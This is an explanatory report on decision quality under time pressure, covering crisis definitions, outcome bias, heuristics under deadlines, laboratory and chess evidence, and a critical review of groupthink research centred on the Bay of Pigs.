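# Decision quality under time pressure in crises and high-stakes groups

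## What is a crisis decision, and how can its quality be judged?

Crisis decision making is the study of how people choose when the stakes are high and time is short. Psychologists work on it in the laboratory, mostly with deadlines of seconds or minutes. Political scientists reconstruct what presidents and cabinets did in the days before a war or a blockade, and other researchers study hospitals, flight crews, power stations and banks. Using this evidence requires deciding what counts as a crisis and how to judge whether a decision made in a hurry was good or bad.

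The political scientist Charles Hermann gave the classic definition in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969). A situation is a crisis when it threatens high-priority goals of the people who must decide, leaves them little time before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Each feature is a matter of degree. Hermann drew them as the three dimensions of a cube, with a different kind of situation at each corner, and placed well-known American decisions inside it. The attack on South Korea in 1950 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 lie near the crisis corner. Britain's notice in February 1947 that it would stop financing Greece was also threatening and unexpected, but Hermann judged that it left Washington more time, and the response grew over fifteen weeks into the Marshall Plan. The Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 was dangerous and urgent, but American officials had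 expected it, and General Clay had proposed an airlift by early April, more than two months before he needed one.

Hermann hypothesized that people decide differently when all three features of the cube are present. He expected the highest levels of government to make crisis decisions, officials to skip normal procedure, and leaders who lacked new information to rely on analogies with past events. He illustrated these expectations with examples but did not test them.

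Later authors dropped surprise from the definition of a crisis. Hermann, writing with Robert Mason in 1980, no longer treated it as necessary, according to a note in Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *Crises in World Politics* (1982). Brecher and Wilkenfeld consider a state in crisis when its leaders perceive a threat, time pressure and a likelihood of military hostilities. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing had left out both surprise and time pressure, and defined a crisis by the perception of a dangerously high probability of war.

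Dropping surprise from the definition of a crisis seems reasonable, since leaders can watch trouble approach for months and still have to decide in a weekend. Surprise does seem to affect how they decide, though. *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton, 2014) examined 81 crises and found that policymakers' perceptions of urgency and surprise helped shape how they made decisions. Nobody expects military hostilities in a reactor accident or a bank run, so a workable definition for such cases needs only a serious threat and little time, with surprise treated as a common aggravating factor.

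### Deadlines, pressure and stress

A time constraint is a deadline for a task. Lisa Ordóñez and Lehman Benson define time pressure as a constraint tight enough that the person feels a need to cope with it, and van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2019) adopt this definition for an experiment on clinicians in *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*. Clinicians in an earlier experiment had taken 6.1 minutes on average to answer a medical question with a search engine, so van der Vegt and colleagues chose limits of three, six and nine minutes. They estimated that the three-minute limit would put people under pressure on 84% of questions and the six-minute limit on half of them. On the other half, the six-minute limit would be a constraint without time pressure. People can also set deadlines for themselves, as leaders often do, and Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello include these in *Time-pressure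 perception and decision making*.

Pressure can also vary while the deadline stays the same. DeDonno and Demaree (2008), in *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, had 163 undergraduates draw 100 cards from four decks. Two of the decks lose money in the long run, and players have to learn which from their wins and losses. Everyone had an instruction to choose within two seconds. One group heard beforehand that the time was usually enough to learn the game, the other that it usually was not. The score was the number of cards from good decks minus the number from bad ones. It averaged 22.49 in the reassured group and 9.14 in the other, or roughly 61 good cards in a hundred against 55. A single announcement at the start made that difference. (It may also have led people to expect failure, and discouragement is not quite the same thing as time pressure.)

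Stress is an even broader category. Danger, exhaustion and fear of blame can all cause it without a deadline, and a deadline can energize people as well as distress them. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe an earlier experiment in which people working to a deadline felt both more anxious and more energetic. In their own survey of 220 professionals, most of them managers, some saw the pressure of a recent decision as a hindrance and others as a challenge that helped.

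This matters because a study usually varies one of these things, and readers then apply the result to the others. The choice of comparison also affects the result. Experiments that compare a deadline with no deadline show more risk-taking than experiments that compare a tight deadline with a looser one, according to *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Consumer Researcher's summary of a meta-analysis of 213 effects from 83 papers. A minister who hears that time pressure makes people reckless should therefore ask what the researchers compared it with.

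### Good decisions that turn out badly

Suppose the mayors of two towns face the same flood, and each can choose between two plans that cost the same and protect the same number of homes. The first mayor picks the plan with an 80% chance of success, and it fails. The second picks the plan with a 30% chance, and it works. Most voters would praise the second mayor and sack the first. But the first made the better decision given what they both knew, because her plan would save the town in about 80 out of 100 such floods, while the other plan would save it in about 30.

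If the two results are independent, the better plan fails and the worse one works in 6% of cases (0.2 × 0.3). The better plan works and the worse one fails in 56%. In the remaining 38%, both work or both fail, so the results don't show which mayor chose better. Outcomes are therefore informative when the options are far apart. They are a weak guide to close calls, which are the decisions people argue about afterwards. With chances of 60% and 50%, the worse plan comes out ahead in 20% of cases and the better plan in only 30%.

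People tend to let a decision's result affect how they rate it, even when they already know everything relevant that the decision maker knew. This tendency is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

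Twenty students is a tiny sample, and because each saw both versions, many remembered their first answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

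Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, and that a series of results from similar decisions gives some idea of the odds. But crises seldom come in series of similar cases. The mayors were also given the figure of 80%, whereas a cabinet has to estimate the odds itself. A leader who reaches that figure by wishful thinking has decided badly even if every later step is sound. Decision quality therefore has to mean how well people decided given what they could have known at the time, including how they came by their options and estimates.

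### The marks of a careful process

Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed the best-known checklist for this in 1977, in the form of seven symptoms of defective decision making. Turned round, it describes a group that

- considers a wide range of options;
- works out everything it is trying to achieve;
- examines the costs and risks of the option it prefers;
- looks again at options it has rejected;
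- searches for new information;
- weighs that information fairly, including whatever tells against its favourite;
- makes contingency plans in case the choice goes wrong.

Janis called this kind of work "vigilant problem-solving". He used the failings to diagnose groupthink, in which a cohesive group puts agreement ahead of weighing alternatives.

Two studies found that groups with better decision-making processes tended to get better results. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, looked for the seven symptoms in presidential decisions during 19 crises since the Second World War and had outside experts rate the outcomes. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, found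 a similar link in 31 cases from 1975 to 1993, using ratings from 21 experts.

Easy crises might allow both careful work and good outcomes, in which case the care would not explain the outcomes. Schafer and Crichlow's results are some evidence against this, because the situational features they measured had very little effect on outcomes or on how well groups handled information. Outcome bias is harder to rule out. Whoever scores the process of a famous crisis probably knows how it ended, and may therefore find more symptoms in the failures. The scores also depend on how complete the historical record was when the researchers read it. The link between careful work and good outcomes is probably real, but 19 and 31 cases with these weaknesses are not enough to show how strong it is.

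### What one more day is worth

Janis and Mann's list does not include speed, and every item on it takes time. In a crisis, delay can cause deaths or financial losses. Officials who carefully survey a dozen options while a reactor overheats have not decided well. *Tell It Like It Is* (Kelman, Sanders and colleagues, 2014), a study of senior executives in the US federal government, considers decisiveness alongside vigilance, and any fair standard has to include both.

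A simple rule connects them. Another day of deliberation is worth having when

*chance that the day changes the decision × gain from the change > cost of waiting a day.*

A ministry must choose between plans A and B for a contaminated water supply. Officials think there is a 70% chance that A is better. If they choose A and are wrong, the mistake will cause $100 million in extra damage. A day of tests would expose the mistake in half of the cases where A is wrong, and would never raise a false alarm. Testing therefore has a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) of changing the decision and avoiding the $100 million in damage, which makes it worth $15 million on average. The officials should test if a day's delay would do $5 million of harm, but if it would do $20 million, they should go ahead with A at once, despite the 30% chance that they are wrong.

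Even at $5 million a day, the officials should not test for long. After one day without bad news, the chance that A is wrong has fallen to about 18%, and a second day of testing is worth about $8.8 million. After two such days, the chance is just under 10%, and a third day is worth about $4.8 million, slightly less than it costs. Testing for a week would look diligent but would be a worse decision than stopping after two days. If the officials would choose A whatever the tests showed, even the first day is worth nothing.

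Leaders in real crises do not have these figures, and the risk of waiting seldom stays the same from one day to the next. In Cuba, Hermann notes, American policymakers thought that once the missiles were operational it would be extremely difficult to remove them without risking that the other side would launch some in retaliation. Waiting a day was much less dangerous before that point than after it. Leaders can sometimes make waiting less risky, too. When the Soviets began to stop traffic to Berlin on 24 June 1948, Clay called for an airlift to start the next day as an interim measure. This stopgap, which could still be abandoned, gave President Truman and his advisers a month before they agreed to enlarge it and keep it going for as long as the blockade lasted.

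### From seconds to days

The evidence on hurried decisions ranges from choices made in seconds to choices made over days. Students in DeDonno and Demaree's study had two seconds to choose each card. Clinicians at a screen and pilots in a cockpit may have minutes. In the Korean crisis, Truman first met his advisers on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday. Kennedy issued the proclamation of the Cuban blockade a week after his first meeting on the missiles.

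Applying findings about card players to presidents needs an argument each time, because their situations differ. A president with five days can consult experts, divide up the work, wait for new intelligence or try to gain time from the other side, while a card player with two seconds cannot consult anyone. The president may also go several nights without proper sleep, which a short card game cannot reproduce. Maule and Summers note that most laboratory research uses students choosing between hypothetical apartments or gambles, and that they knew of no work on whether the effects hold for experienced managers deciding for their organisations. Their survey is a start on that question, although it relies on managers' memories of their own decisions.

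Decisions made over minutes and decisions made over days may share the same shortage of time. A cabinet with five days to answer a month's worth of questions could be as short of time, relative to its task, as a clinician with three minutes for a six-minute question, and it may take some of the same shortcuts. This hypothesis gains support when the same effect appears at several time scales and there is reason to think the same mechanism produces it.

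People in office need to know which habits, rules and arrangements improve a decision that they have only days to make. The decision may concern an invasion, a failing bank or a damaged reactor, and perhaps AI, if its progress leaves governments and companies only days to respond to a dangerous new system.

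## What does a deadline do to one person's judgment?

A person with too little time for a decision can work faster (which psychologists call acceleration), look at less of the information (filtration), or choose by a simpler rule. The simpler rule is usually a heuristic, which ignores part of the available information. A doctor whose appointments shrink from twenty minutes to ten might at first talk faster. If that isn't enough, she might ask a patient with chest pain only about the pain. Eventually she might stop comparing diagnoses and send everyone over fifty for a heart scan.

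Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, suggested that people adapt in roughly that order as time gets shorter. They ran a computer simulation to measure how much accuracy different rules lose when time runs out, and then two small experiments to see what people do.

### Ten rules and a limited number of steps

The simulated choices had two, five or eight options, each scored on two, five or eight attributes. Each attribute had a weight for its importance. The weights were similar in half of the conditions and very unequal in the other half. Some sets of options could include a dominated option, one that another option matches or beats on every attribute, while other sets had none. Combining the two kinds of weights with the two kinds of sets gave four environments.

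Payne and colleagues broke each rule down into elementary operations, such as reading a score, dropping an option, comparing two scores, adding or multiplying, and measured effort by counting them. They assumed that every operation takes about the same time, so they could represent deadlines as caps of 150, 100 and 50 operations. Weighing every attribute of every option takes about 28 operations with two options and two attributes, and about 400 with eight of each.

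They scored accuracy like this:

*relative accuracy = (value of the rule's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of the best choice − value of a random choice)*

An option's value is the weighted total of its scores. A rule gets 1 if it always finds the best option and 0 if it does no better than chance. When the operations ran out, rules that add up scores chose the best option so far, and elimination rules chose at random from the remaining options. The table averages the results over the four environments.

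| Rule | How to choose | Operations with no limit | Accuracy, no limit | Accuracy, 100 operations | Accuracy, 50 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | Multiply each score by its weight, add them up, take the highest total | 160 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Equal weights | Add up the scores and ignore the weights | 85 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Lexicographic | Take the best option on the most important attribute | 60 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
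| Lexicographic with near-ties | The same, but treat close scores as tied and go to the next attribute | 79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Elimination by aspects | Drop options below a cutoff on the most important attribute, then the next, until one remains | 85 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Majority of attributes | Compare options in pairs and keep the one that wins on more attributes | 144 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
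| Satisficing | Take the first option that passes a cutoff on every attribute | 55 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Elimination, then weighted adding | Eliminate down to three options or fewer, then weigh those | 104 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Elimination, then majority | Eliminate down to three options or fewer, then compare pairs | 88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Random | Pick any option | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 operations, weighing everything is still about as good as any shortcut. With 50 it does worse than most of them. Its lowest score was 0.12, in the environment with similar weights and no dominated options, where elimination by aspects slipped only from 0.54 to 0.48. These averages probably understate the collapse on large problems, since the smallest ones usually fit within 50 operations anyway. (The text of the 1986 report gives elimination by aspects an average of 0.69 without a limit. Its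 table averages 0.61, and 0.69 is the average with 150 operations. Payne and colleagues do not explain why a loose limit should beat no limit.)

No shortcut was best in every environment. With 50 operations, elimination by aspects came first or tied for first in three of the four environments. In the fourth, where the weights were similar and dominated options were possible, adding up the scores with equal weights reached 0.72. Picking a good shortcut therefore takes some knowledge of the problem, which a person in a hurry may not have.

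A small example shows why weighing every factor works so much worse under a deadline. An official has to choose one of five sites for people fleeing a flood. Each site has a score from 0 to 10 on every factor, and safety counts six times as much as supplies.

| Site | Safety (×6) | Access (×3) | Supplies (×1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 9 | 57 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 55 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 8 | 53 |
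| D | 9 | 5 | 4 | 73 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 3 | 54 |

Each score takes a one-minute phone call. In fifteen minutes the official can collect them all and choose D. If she has only six minutes and insists on complete information on each site, she can cover two sites. If she starts with A and B, she will settle for A. She finds D only if it is one of the first two sites she checks, which happens in 40% of random orders. If she instead asks all five about safety and drops every site that scores below 6, she has her answer in five minutes.

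The example makes the shortcut look better than it is, because the site that does best on the most important attribute is also the best overall. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting*, two hotels tie on price, which matters most. Hotel B leads 7 to 5 on the next attribute, so anyone who decides on the first difference will book it. But weighing all four attributes favours Hotel A by 8 points. A quick look at every option is likely to work better when there is no time for a full comparison and one or two considerations outweigh the rest.

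### What students did with fifteen seconds

In the first of their experiments with people, Payne and colleagues gave 16 Duke undergraduates 40 choices among four gambles, with up to $9.99 to win. Boxes on a screen hid the odds and payoffs. Students opened a box by moving the mouse onto it, so the computer recorded what they looked at, in what order and for how long. Half the choices had a 15-second limit. In pilot tests, people without a limit had taken about 50 seconds.

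Under the time limit, students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent 40% of their looking time on the most likely outcome, up from 37%. They were also slightly more inclined to compare all four gambles on one outcome before turning to the next, as someone using elimination by aspects would. That shift narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but students also divided their time less evenly among the outcomes, which fits the same change of strategy.

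In the second experiment, ten other students had a limit of 25 seconds. They also worked faster, and may have concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome, but they did not change the order in which they compared things. Payne and colleagues therefore proposed that people first speed up, then filter information, and only then change their strategy.

The evidence for that sequence is weak. It comes from comparing 16 students with ten others, none of whom faced both limits, and a shift as slight as the one in the first experiment could easily go undetected in a group of ten. In *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty* (2000), people with a deadline coped in several ways, and the effects depended on the task, especially on how much effort the safe option required. The sequence is probably a tendency that varies with the person and the problem.

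It is also unclear how much credit people deserve for simplifying, since someone without time to finish a full comparison has to do something simpler, whether or not it is a good idea. Their accuracy is more informative than the fact that they simplified. In the first twenty choices, the 15-second limit cut the students' relative accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the last twenty, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it. A short run of practice seems to have eliminated the loss, which is encouraging for anyone who trains people with drills. But the students practised on only one kind of gamble, and the next crisis may look nothing like the drill.

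### How much harm do deadlines do?

*A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008) pooled 827 effects from 125 publications and found that time pressure makes performance slightly worse on average across many kinds of task. On tasks of perception and thinking, people got faster but less accurate. The overall effect appears to be small because it combines gains in speed with losses in accuracy, so it shouldn't reassure people whose errors could be dangerous, such as reactor operators. Results also differed a great deal between studies, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular task.

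Deadlines have no consistent effect on risk taking. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a meta-analysis by Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024), 38.5% of the effects pointed to more risk taking under time pressure and 61.5% to less. The results depend partly on whether researchers compared a deadline with no deadline or with a looser one. Hurried people were more cautious when the time limit was vague, when they read about the odds instead of learning them from experience, and when outcomes were framed as losses. Actual choices showed less appetite for risk than answers to questions about attitudes did.

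Experiments on losses still give conflicting results. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026), Gong, Wang and colleagues told students that they had a sum such as 60 yuan. The students could gamble, with a 25% chance of keeping it all, or take a safe option worded as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", which amount to the same thing. People tend to play safe when the wording mentions a gain and to gamble when it mentions a loss, which psychologists call the framing effect. A one-second limit made this effect much stronger among the 26 students in the analysis. Under the limit, they gambled in 11% of the choices worded as gains and 85% of those worded as losses, compared with 36% and 49% when they had time. Eye tracking showed that students looked more often at the gamble when unhurried and at the safe option when hurried.

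The size of this effect is open to doubt. Gong and colleagues told the unhurried students to consider carefully and gave them their points after each choice. They told the hurried students to be as quick as possible and gave them feedback only when they were late, so time was not the only difference between the groups. A second breakdown of the unhurried students' loss choices averages 63% instead of 49%, which would make the rise much smaller. In a further experiment with 24 students, the time limit significantly changed the framing effect only when the analysis accounted for the order in which the options appeared.

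Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, found the opposite pattern for losses. They gave each of 40 students a time limit based on the student's speed in practice. Hurried students gambled over losses in 32% of choices, compared with 38% when they had more time. They gambled slightly more over gains, though that difference could be due to chance. When 49 other students learned the odds by sampling outcomes, time pressure did not change their risk taking. These experiments are not directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues, who reworded a single outcome and whose hurried students took less than one second. Wegier and Spaniol used separate gambles for gains and losses, and their hurried students took nearly three seconds. The pooled evidence on losses is closer to Wegier and Spaniol's result. Even so, these studies are not enough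 to predict whether a hurried cabinet would take more risks or fewer.

People with little time to decide are also more likely to accept the default, the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, asked 119 people online to imagine giving a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. With two seconds to decide, 73% chose to donate when donating was preselected, and 31% when keeping the money was preselected. With unlimited time, the figures were 50% and 57%, a difference that could be chance. In a repeat with 222 people, they were 86% and 32% with the time limit, and 74% and 57% without it. The effect also appeared among people who did not know that their time was short, so it does not depend on feeling hurried.

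Two seconds is barely enough to read the preselected answer and click on the other one, so some people probably kept the default because they had no time to change it. White and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which people took between about twenty seconds and five minutes, and decision time made no difference to how strongly the default influenced them. A draft order that goes out unless a minister objects may well have an advantage over other options after two days of meetings, but that needs separate evidence.

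### Danger, expertise and speed

People in a crisis often face danger as well as time pressure, and danger can impair judgment even without a deadline. The psychologist Giora Keinan had 101 students solve decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some worked under a threat they could control, some under a threat they could not control, and some under no threat. The threatened students were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. The way students went through the alternatives was related to how often they answered correctly.

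Keinan's result matters for remedies. If a leader stops looking too early because of the danger, an extra day may not help much. (Organizations may narrow their search under threat too, a claim that researchers call threat rigidity.)

But an incomplete search is sometimes better. Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that rapid, selective search led to better decisions on a naval task than systematic review did. The task probably explains the difference from Keinan's result. His students had a fixed set of alternatives and all the time they wanted, so they gained nothing by skipping some. At sea, the situation can change while an operator is still assessing it, and a full review may take too long to be useful.

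Experts may also need to search less because they start with a better option. In Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions, an expert recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and this brings a workable action to mind. She imagines carrying it out. If it seems to go well, she does it, and if she foresees a problem, she adjusts it or moves on to the next idea, without comparing the options side by side. A fire commander might think at once of sending a crew in through the back door, picture them on the stairs, realize that the floor could give way, and put a ladder to the window instead.

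This is close to satisficing, which had an accuracy of only 0.18 in the simulation, even without a time limit. But the simulation presented options in no useful order. If experience brings a good option to mind first, taking the first one that works can be an excellent rule.

Whether experience helps a person judge well under a deadline depends on where the person got it. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had started from opposing views of intuition, agreed in 2009 on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the signs a person notices to predict what will happen, and the person needs enough practice with feedback to learn those signs. Firefighters often meet both conditions. Even a president with a long career has had very little practice at nuclear standoffs, and a wholly new kind of crisis may offer no familiar pattern.

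Professional chess meets both conditions and leaves an unusually good record of how fast and how well experts decide. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 tournament games. All the players had ratings of at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level, and at least two hours of thinking time per game. Sunde and colleagues left out the first fifteen moves, which players often know by heart, and used a chess program far stronger than any human to judge the rest.

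Faster moves were better on average, but among moves that took equally long, players did worse when they had less time left on the clock. These results can both be true if players move faster in easy positions. Suppose a player finds the right move 95% of the time in easy positions, which take her one minute, and 70% of the time in hard positions, which take her ten. If she runs short of time and has to play the hard positions in four minutes, she may drop to 60% in those positions. Time pressure has then made her play worse, even though her fastest moves are still her best.

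Difficulty may not fully explain why faster chess moves tend to be better. Sunde and colleagues found that faster moves were still better after controlling for the complexity of each position and the gap between the best and second-best moves. But a position can be hard for a particular player in ways that a program does not measure, and players may move quickly partly because they understand the position.

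An earlier paper, *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), compared players' moves with those of a program about as strong as they were. Players with little time left departed from the program's choices more often and did worse. Players' quick moves also departed from them more often but tended to be better, which suggests that experience gave the players something the program's calculations missed. The paper uses tournaments from the same website and years as the later one, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, the two papers suggest that a quick answer from a practised expert is not a sign of carelessness, and that giving the expert less time is a poor way to get better answers.

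### The people who run out of time

When a time limit is tight, some participants miss it, and researchers often leave them out of the results. Gong and colleagues excluded anyone who left more than a quarter of the hurried choices unanswered. In *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects*, Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018) measured how much such exclusions can affect the results. They gave 379 people in Munich, mostly students, 24 choices between lotteries with a tight limit and 24 with plenty of time. An unanswered choice counted as the worst loss on offer, yet 90 people ran out of time.

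Across all participants, the deadline increased the average expected loss from €1.18 to €1.47 per choice. Among the 289 who finished in time, the loss rose only from €1.21 to €1.22, so a researcher who dropped the late participants would have concluded that the deadline did almost no harm. The size of the harm depends on the penalty Kocher and colleagues chose for not answering in time, because the late participants did about as well as the others on the questions they answered. But there is also a penalty for not answering in time under many real deadlines.

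The people who ran out of time had made better decisions when time was plentiful, with an average loss of €1.08. They took longer over each choice and were less easily drawn to a lottery by one eye-catching gain. Under the time limit they kept working the same way and budgeted their time badly, spending too long on the early choices and leaving no time for the later ones. A minister with six urgent files could make the same mistake by spending the whole morning on the first.

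It is harder to generalize from students to leaders because, as Kocher and colleagues point out, people outside the laboratory choose their work partly by how well they cope with pressure. Commanders and traders may therefore suffer less from a deadline than students randomly assigned to one. That does not mean they decide better. If organizations promote people for being quick, they may pass over those who would make the best use of an extra day.

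The other large gap is in the time allowed. Most of these limits were between one second and half a minute per choice, and even a chess player has only hours. Someone with days to decide can also ask for help. If the official choosing a flood shelter had four colleagues with telephones, the five of them could collect all fifteen scores in three minutes and weigh every site properly.

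## Do groups under pressure stop weighing alternatives?

A group can collect more information than one person in the same time, but this helps only if members say what they know and others take it into account. Janis thought that close-knit groups in a crisis often fail to do this. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Cuban exiles backed by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. *Lessons Unlearned* (Warner, 1998) describes the invasion's last day, 19 April, when the exiles' commander pleaded all day for supplies and air cover and sent his final message with Castro's tanks in sight. President Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with some of the most capable advisers in Washington.

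### How groupthink is supposed to work

In Janis's theory, the chain of causes starts with a cohesive group, whose members like each other and value belonging to it. Cohesion is not harmful by itself, but the risk grows when the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite plan, it has no settled method for examining options, and its members think alike. Stress adds to the risk, especially if members see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's or have recently failed at something. Agreeing makes the stress easier to bear, so members start to seek agreement for its own sake. Eight symptoms follow, then the seven failings on Janis and Mann's checklist, and finally a decision that is likely to turn out badly.

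In *Groupthink*, Janis takes most of his examples of the symptoms from the Bay of Pigs, but the example of rationalization below comes from the Vietnam War.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
| Rationalization | Someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing did not bring North Vietnam to peace talks. The answer was that another four weeks would. |
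| Belief in the group's morality | Senator Fulbright told the group his misgivings. Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers assumed that Castro had a feeble air force and a weak army, and was not clever enough to put down uprisings. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let CIA officials rebut each doubt at once and did not ask whether anyone shared it. |
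| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, objected in a memorandum but said little in the meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Everyone seemed to agree, while Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense held very different assumptions about the plan. |
| Mindguards, who shield the leader from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on those of three officials outside the group. |

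In Janis's theory of groupthink, cohesion has two opposite effects. Janis accepted that people who feel secure in a group are less afraid of being punished for disagreeing, which should make them speak more freely. But he thought they also become keener to avoid disunity, and so talk themselves into believing the group's plan is sound. For groupthink to occur, the second effect must be stronger.

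### The Bay of Pigs reconsidered

Later evidence has weakened Janis's account of his main example. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, drew on declassified records, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had claimed, and that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, wanting above all to avoid a political loss and damage to his reputation. A president who chooses on those grounds can approve a bad plan even after an open discussion.

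Gleijeses (2009), in *Ships in the Night*, drew on declassified papers and interviews with people from the CIA, the White House and the State Department. He traced the disaster partly to a misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House, each of which thought it knew what the other had in mind. Other scholars still looked for an explanation within the group, but a different one from Janis's. Janis thought Kennedy's advisers were too close, whereas *Beyond Groupthink*, a 1997 collection edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, includes a chapter on whether they suffered from "newgroup syndrome". The administration was less than three months old, and people who hardly know one another may keep quiet because they are unsure of their standing.

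Some of Janis's evidence fits more than one of these explanations. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting, saying the president had already made up his mind. Kennedy may have been protecting the group's harmony, or simply reporting that the decision had been made. Schlesinger's silence is better established, because he later wrote that he bitterly reproached himself for it.

### Which links in the chain hold up?

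Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, judged *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) the most rigorous comparison of historical cases. Tetlock and colleagues used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group by how well each one describes it. They applied it to ten decisions, using books and articles about each, and compared the results with the pattern that a perfect example of groupthink would produce. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) presents a 100-statement Q-sort for organizations.

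The five decisions Janis had attributed to groupthink matched that pattern, and his two examples of good process, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, matched the pattern of a careful group. Tetlock and colleagues also examined three decisions that Janis had suspected of groupthink but never analysed. Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany looked like groupthink. The American attempts to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not, although the Iran mission was a disaster.

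A statistical test of the causal chain partly supported Janis. Faults in the group's structure and procedures, such as insulation and a biased leader, were strongly linked to seeking agreement, which was linked to the symptoms of groupthink and, through them, to failings in decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to seeking agreement. However, the test covered ten decisions, which is very few for a model with this many parts, and the raters relied on accounts by writers who knew the outcomes.

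The weak result for stress does not show that stress is harmless. In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases and split the missile crisis into two decisions, for a total of eight. In their critical review *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) point out that all eight involved a cohesive group under external threat. A condition present in every case cannot explain why only some of the decisions went wrong. The same problem applies to time pressure, which Esser reports did not predict groupthink in either analysis.

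McCauley's other six conditions, which could vary, were present in 21 of 36 possible instances in the groupthink decisions (58%) and in 5 of 12 in the good ones (42%). Watergate had all six, and without it the first figure falls to 15 of 30 (50%). McCauley still considered the best predictors to be insulation, a leader who promotes a plan, and similarity among members, but the numbers are too small for much confidence. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examined the 19 Cold War crises that Herek, Janis and Huth had used. It identified five conditions behind errors in handling information, which included a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedure but not insulation.

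Esser found that experiments gave weak support or none to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Researchers made student groups more cohesive by putting friends together, telling strangers that they were compatible, or offering a prize to the best group. In three studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, as one would expect if feeling accepted makes it easier to disagree. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though there were signs that cohesion does harm in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

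In 1992, Marlene Turner and her colleagues got results closer to Janis's account when they told some groups that a video of them would be used in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did loosely connected groups that faced no threat. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for performing badly, which suggests that fear of looking foolish contributed to the poor decisions.

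The evidence on leaders is stronger. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, trained leaders either encouraged discussion or pressed for their own solution. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Carrie Leana found that groups tended to go along with a directive leader who stated a preference early. But members agreed with the solution less in private than they did under other leaders, so such a leader hears more support than there is. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted a solution also discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Choosing members inclined to conform made no difference.

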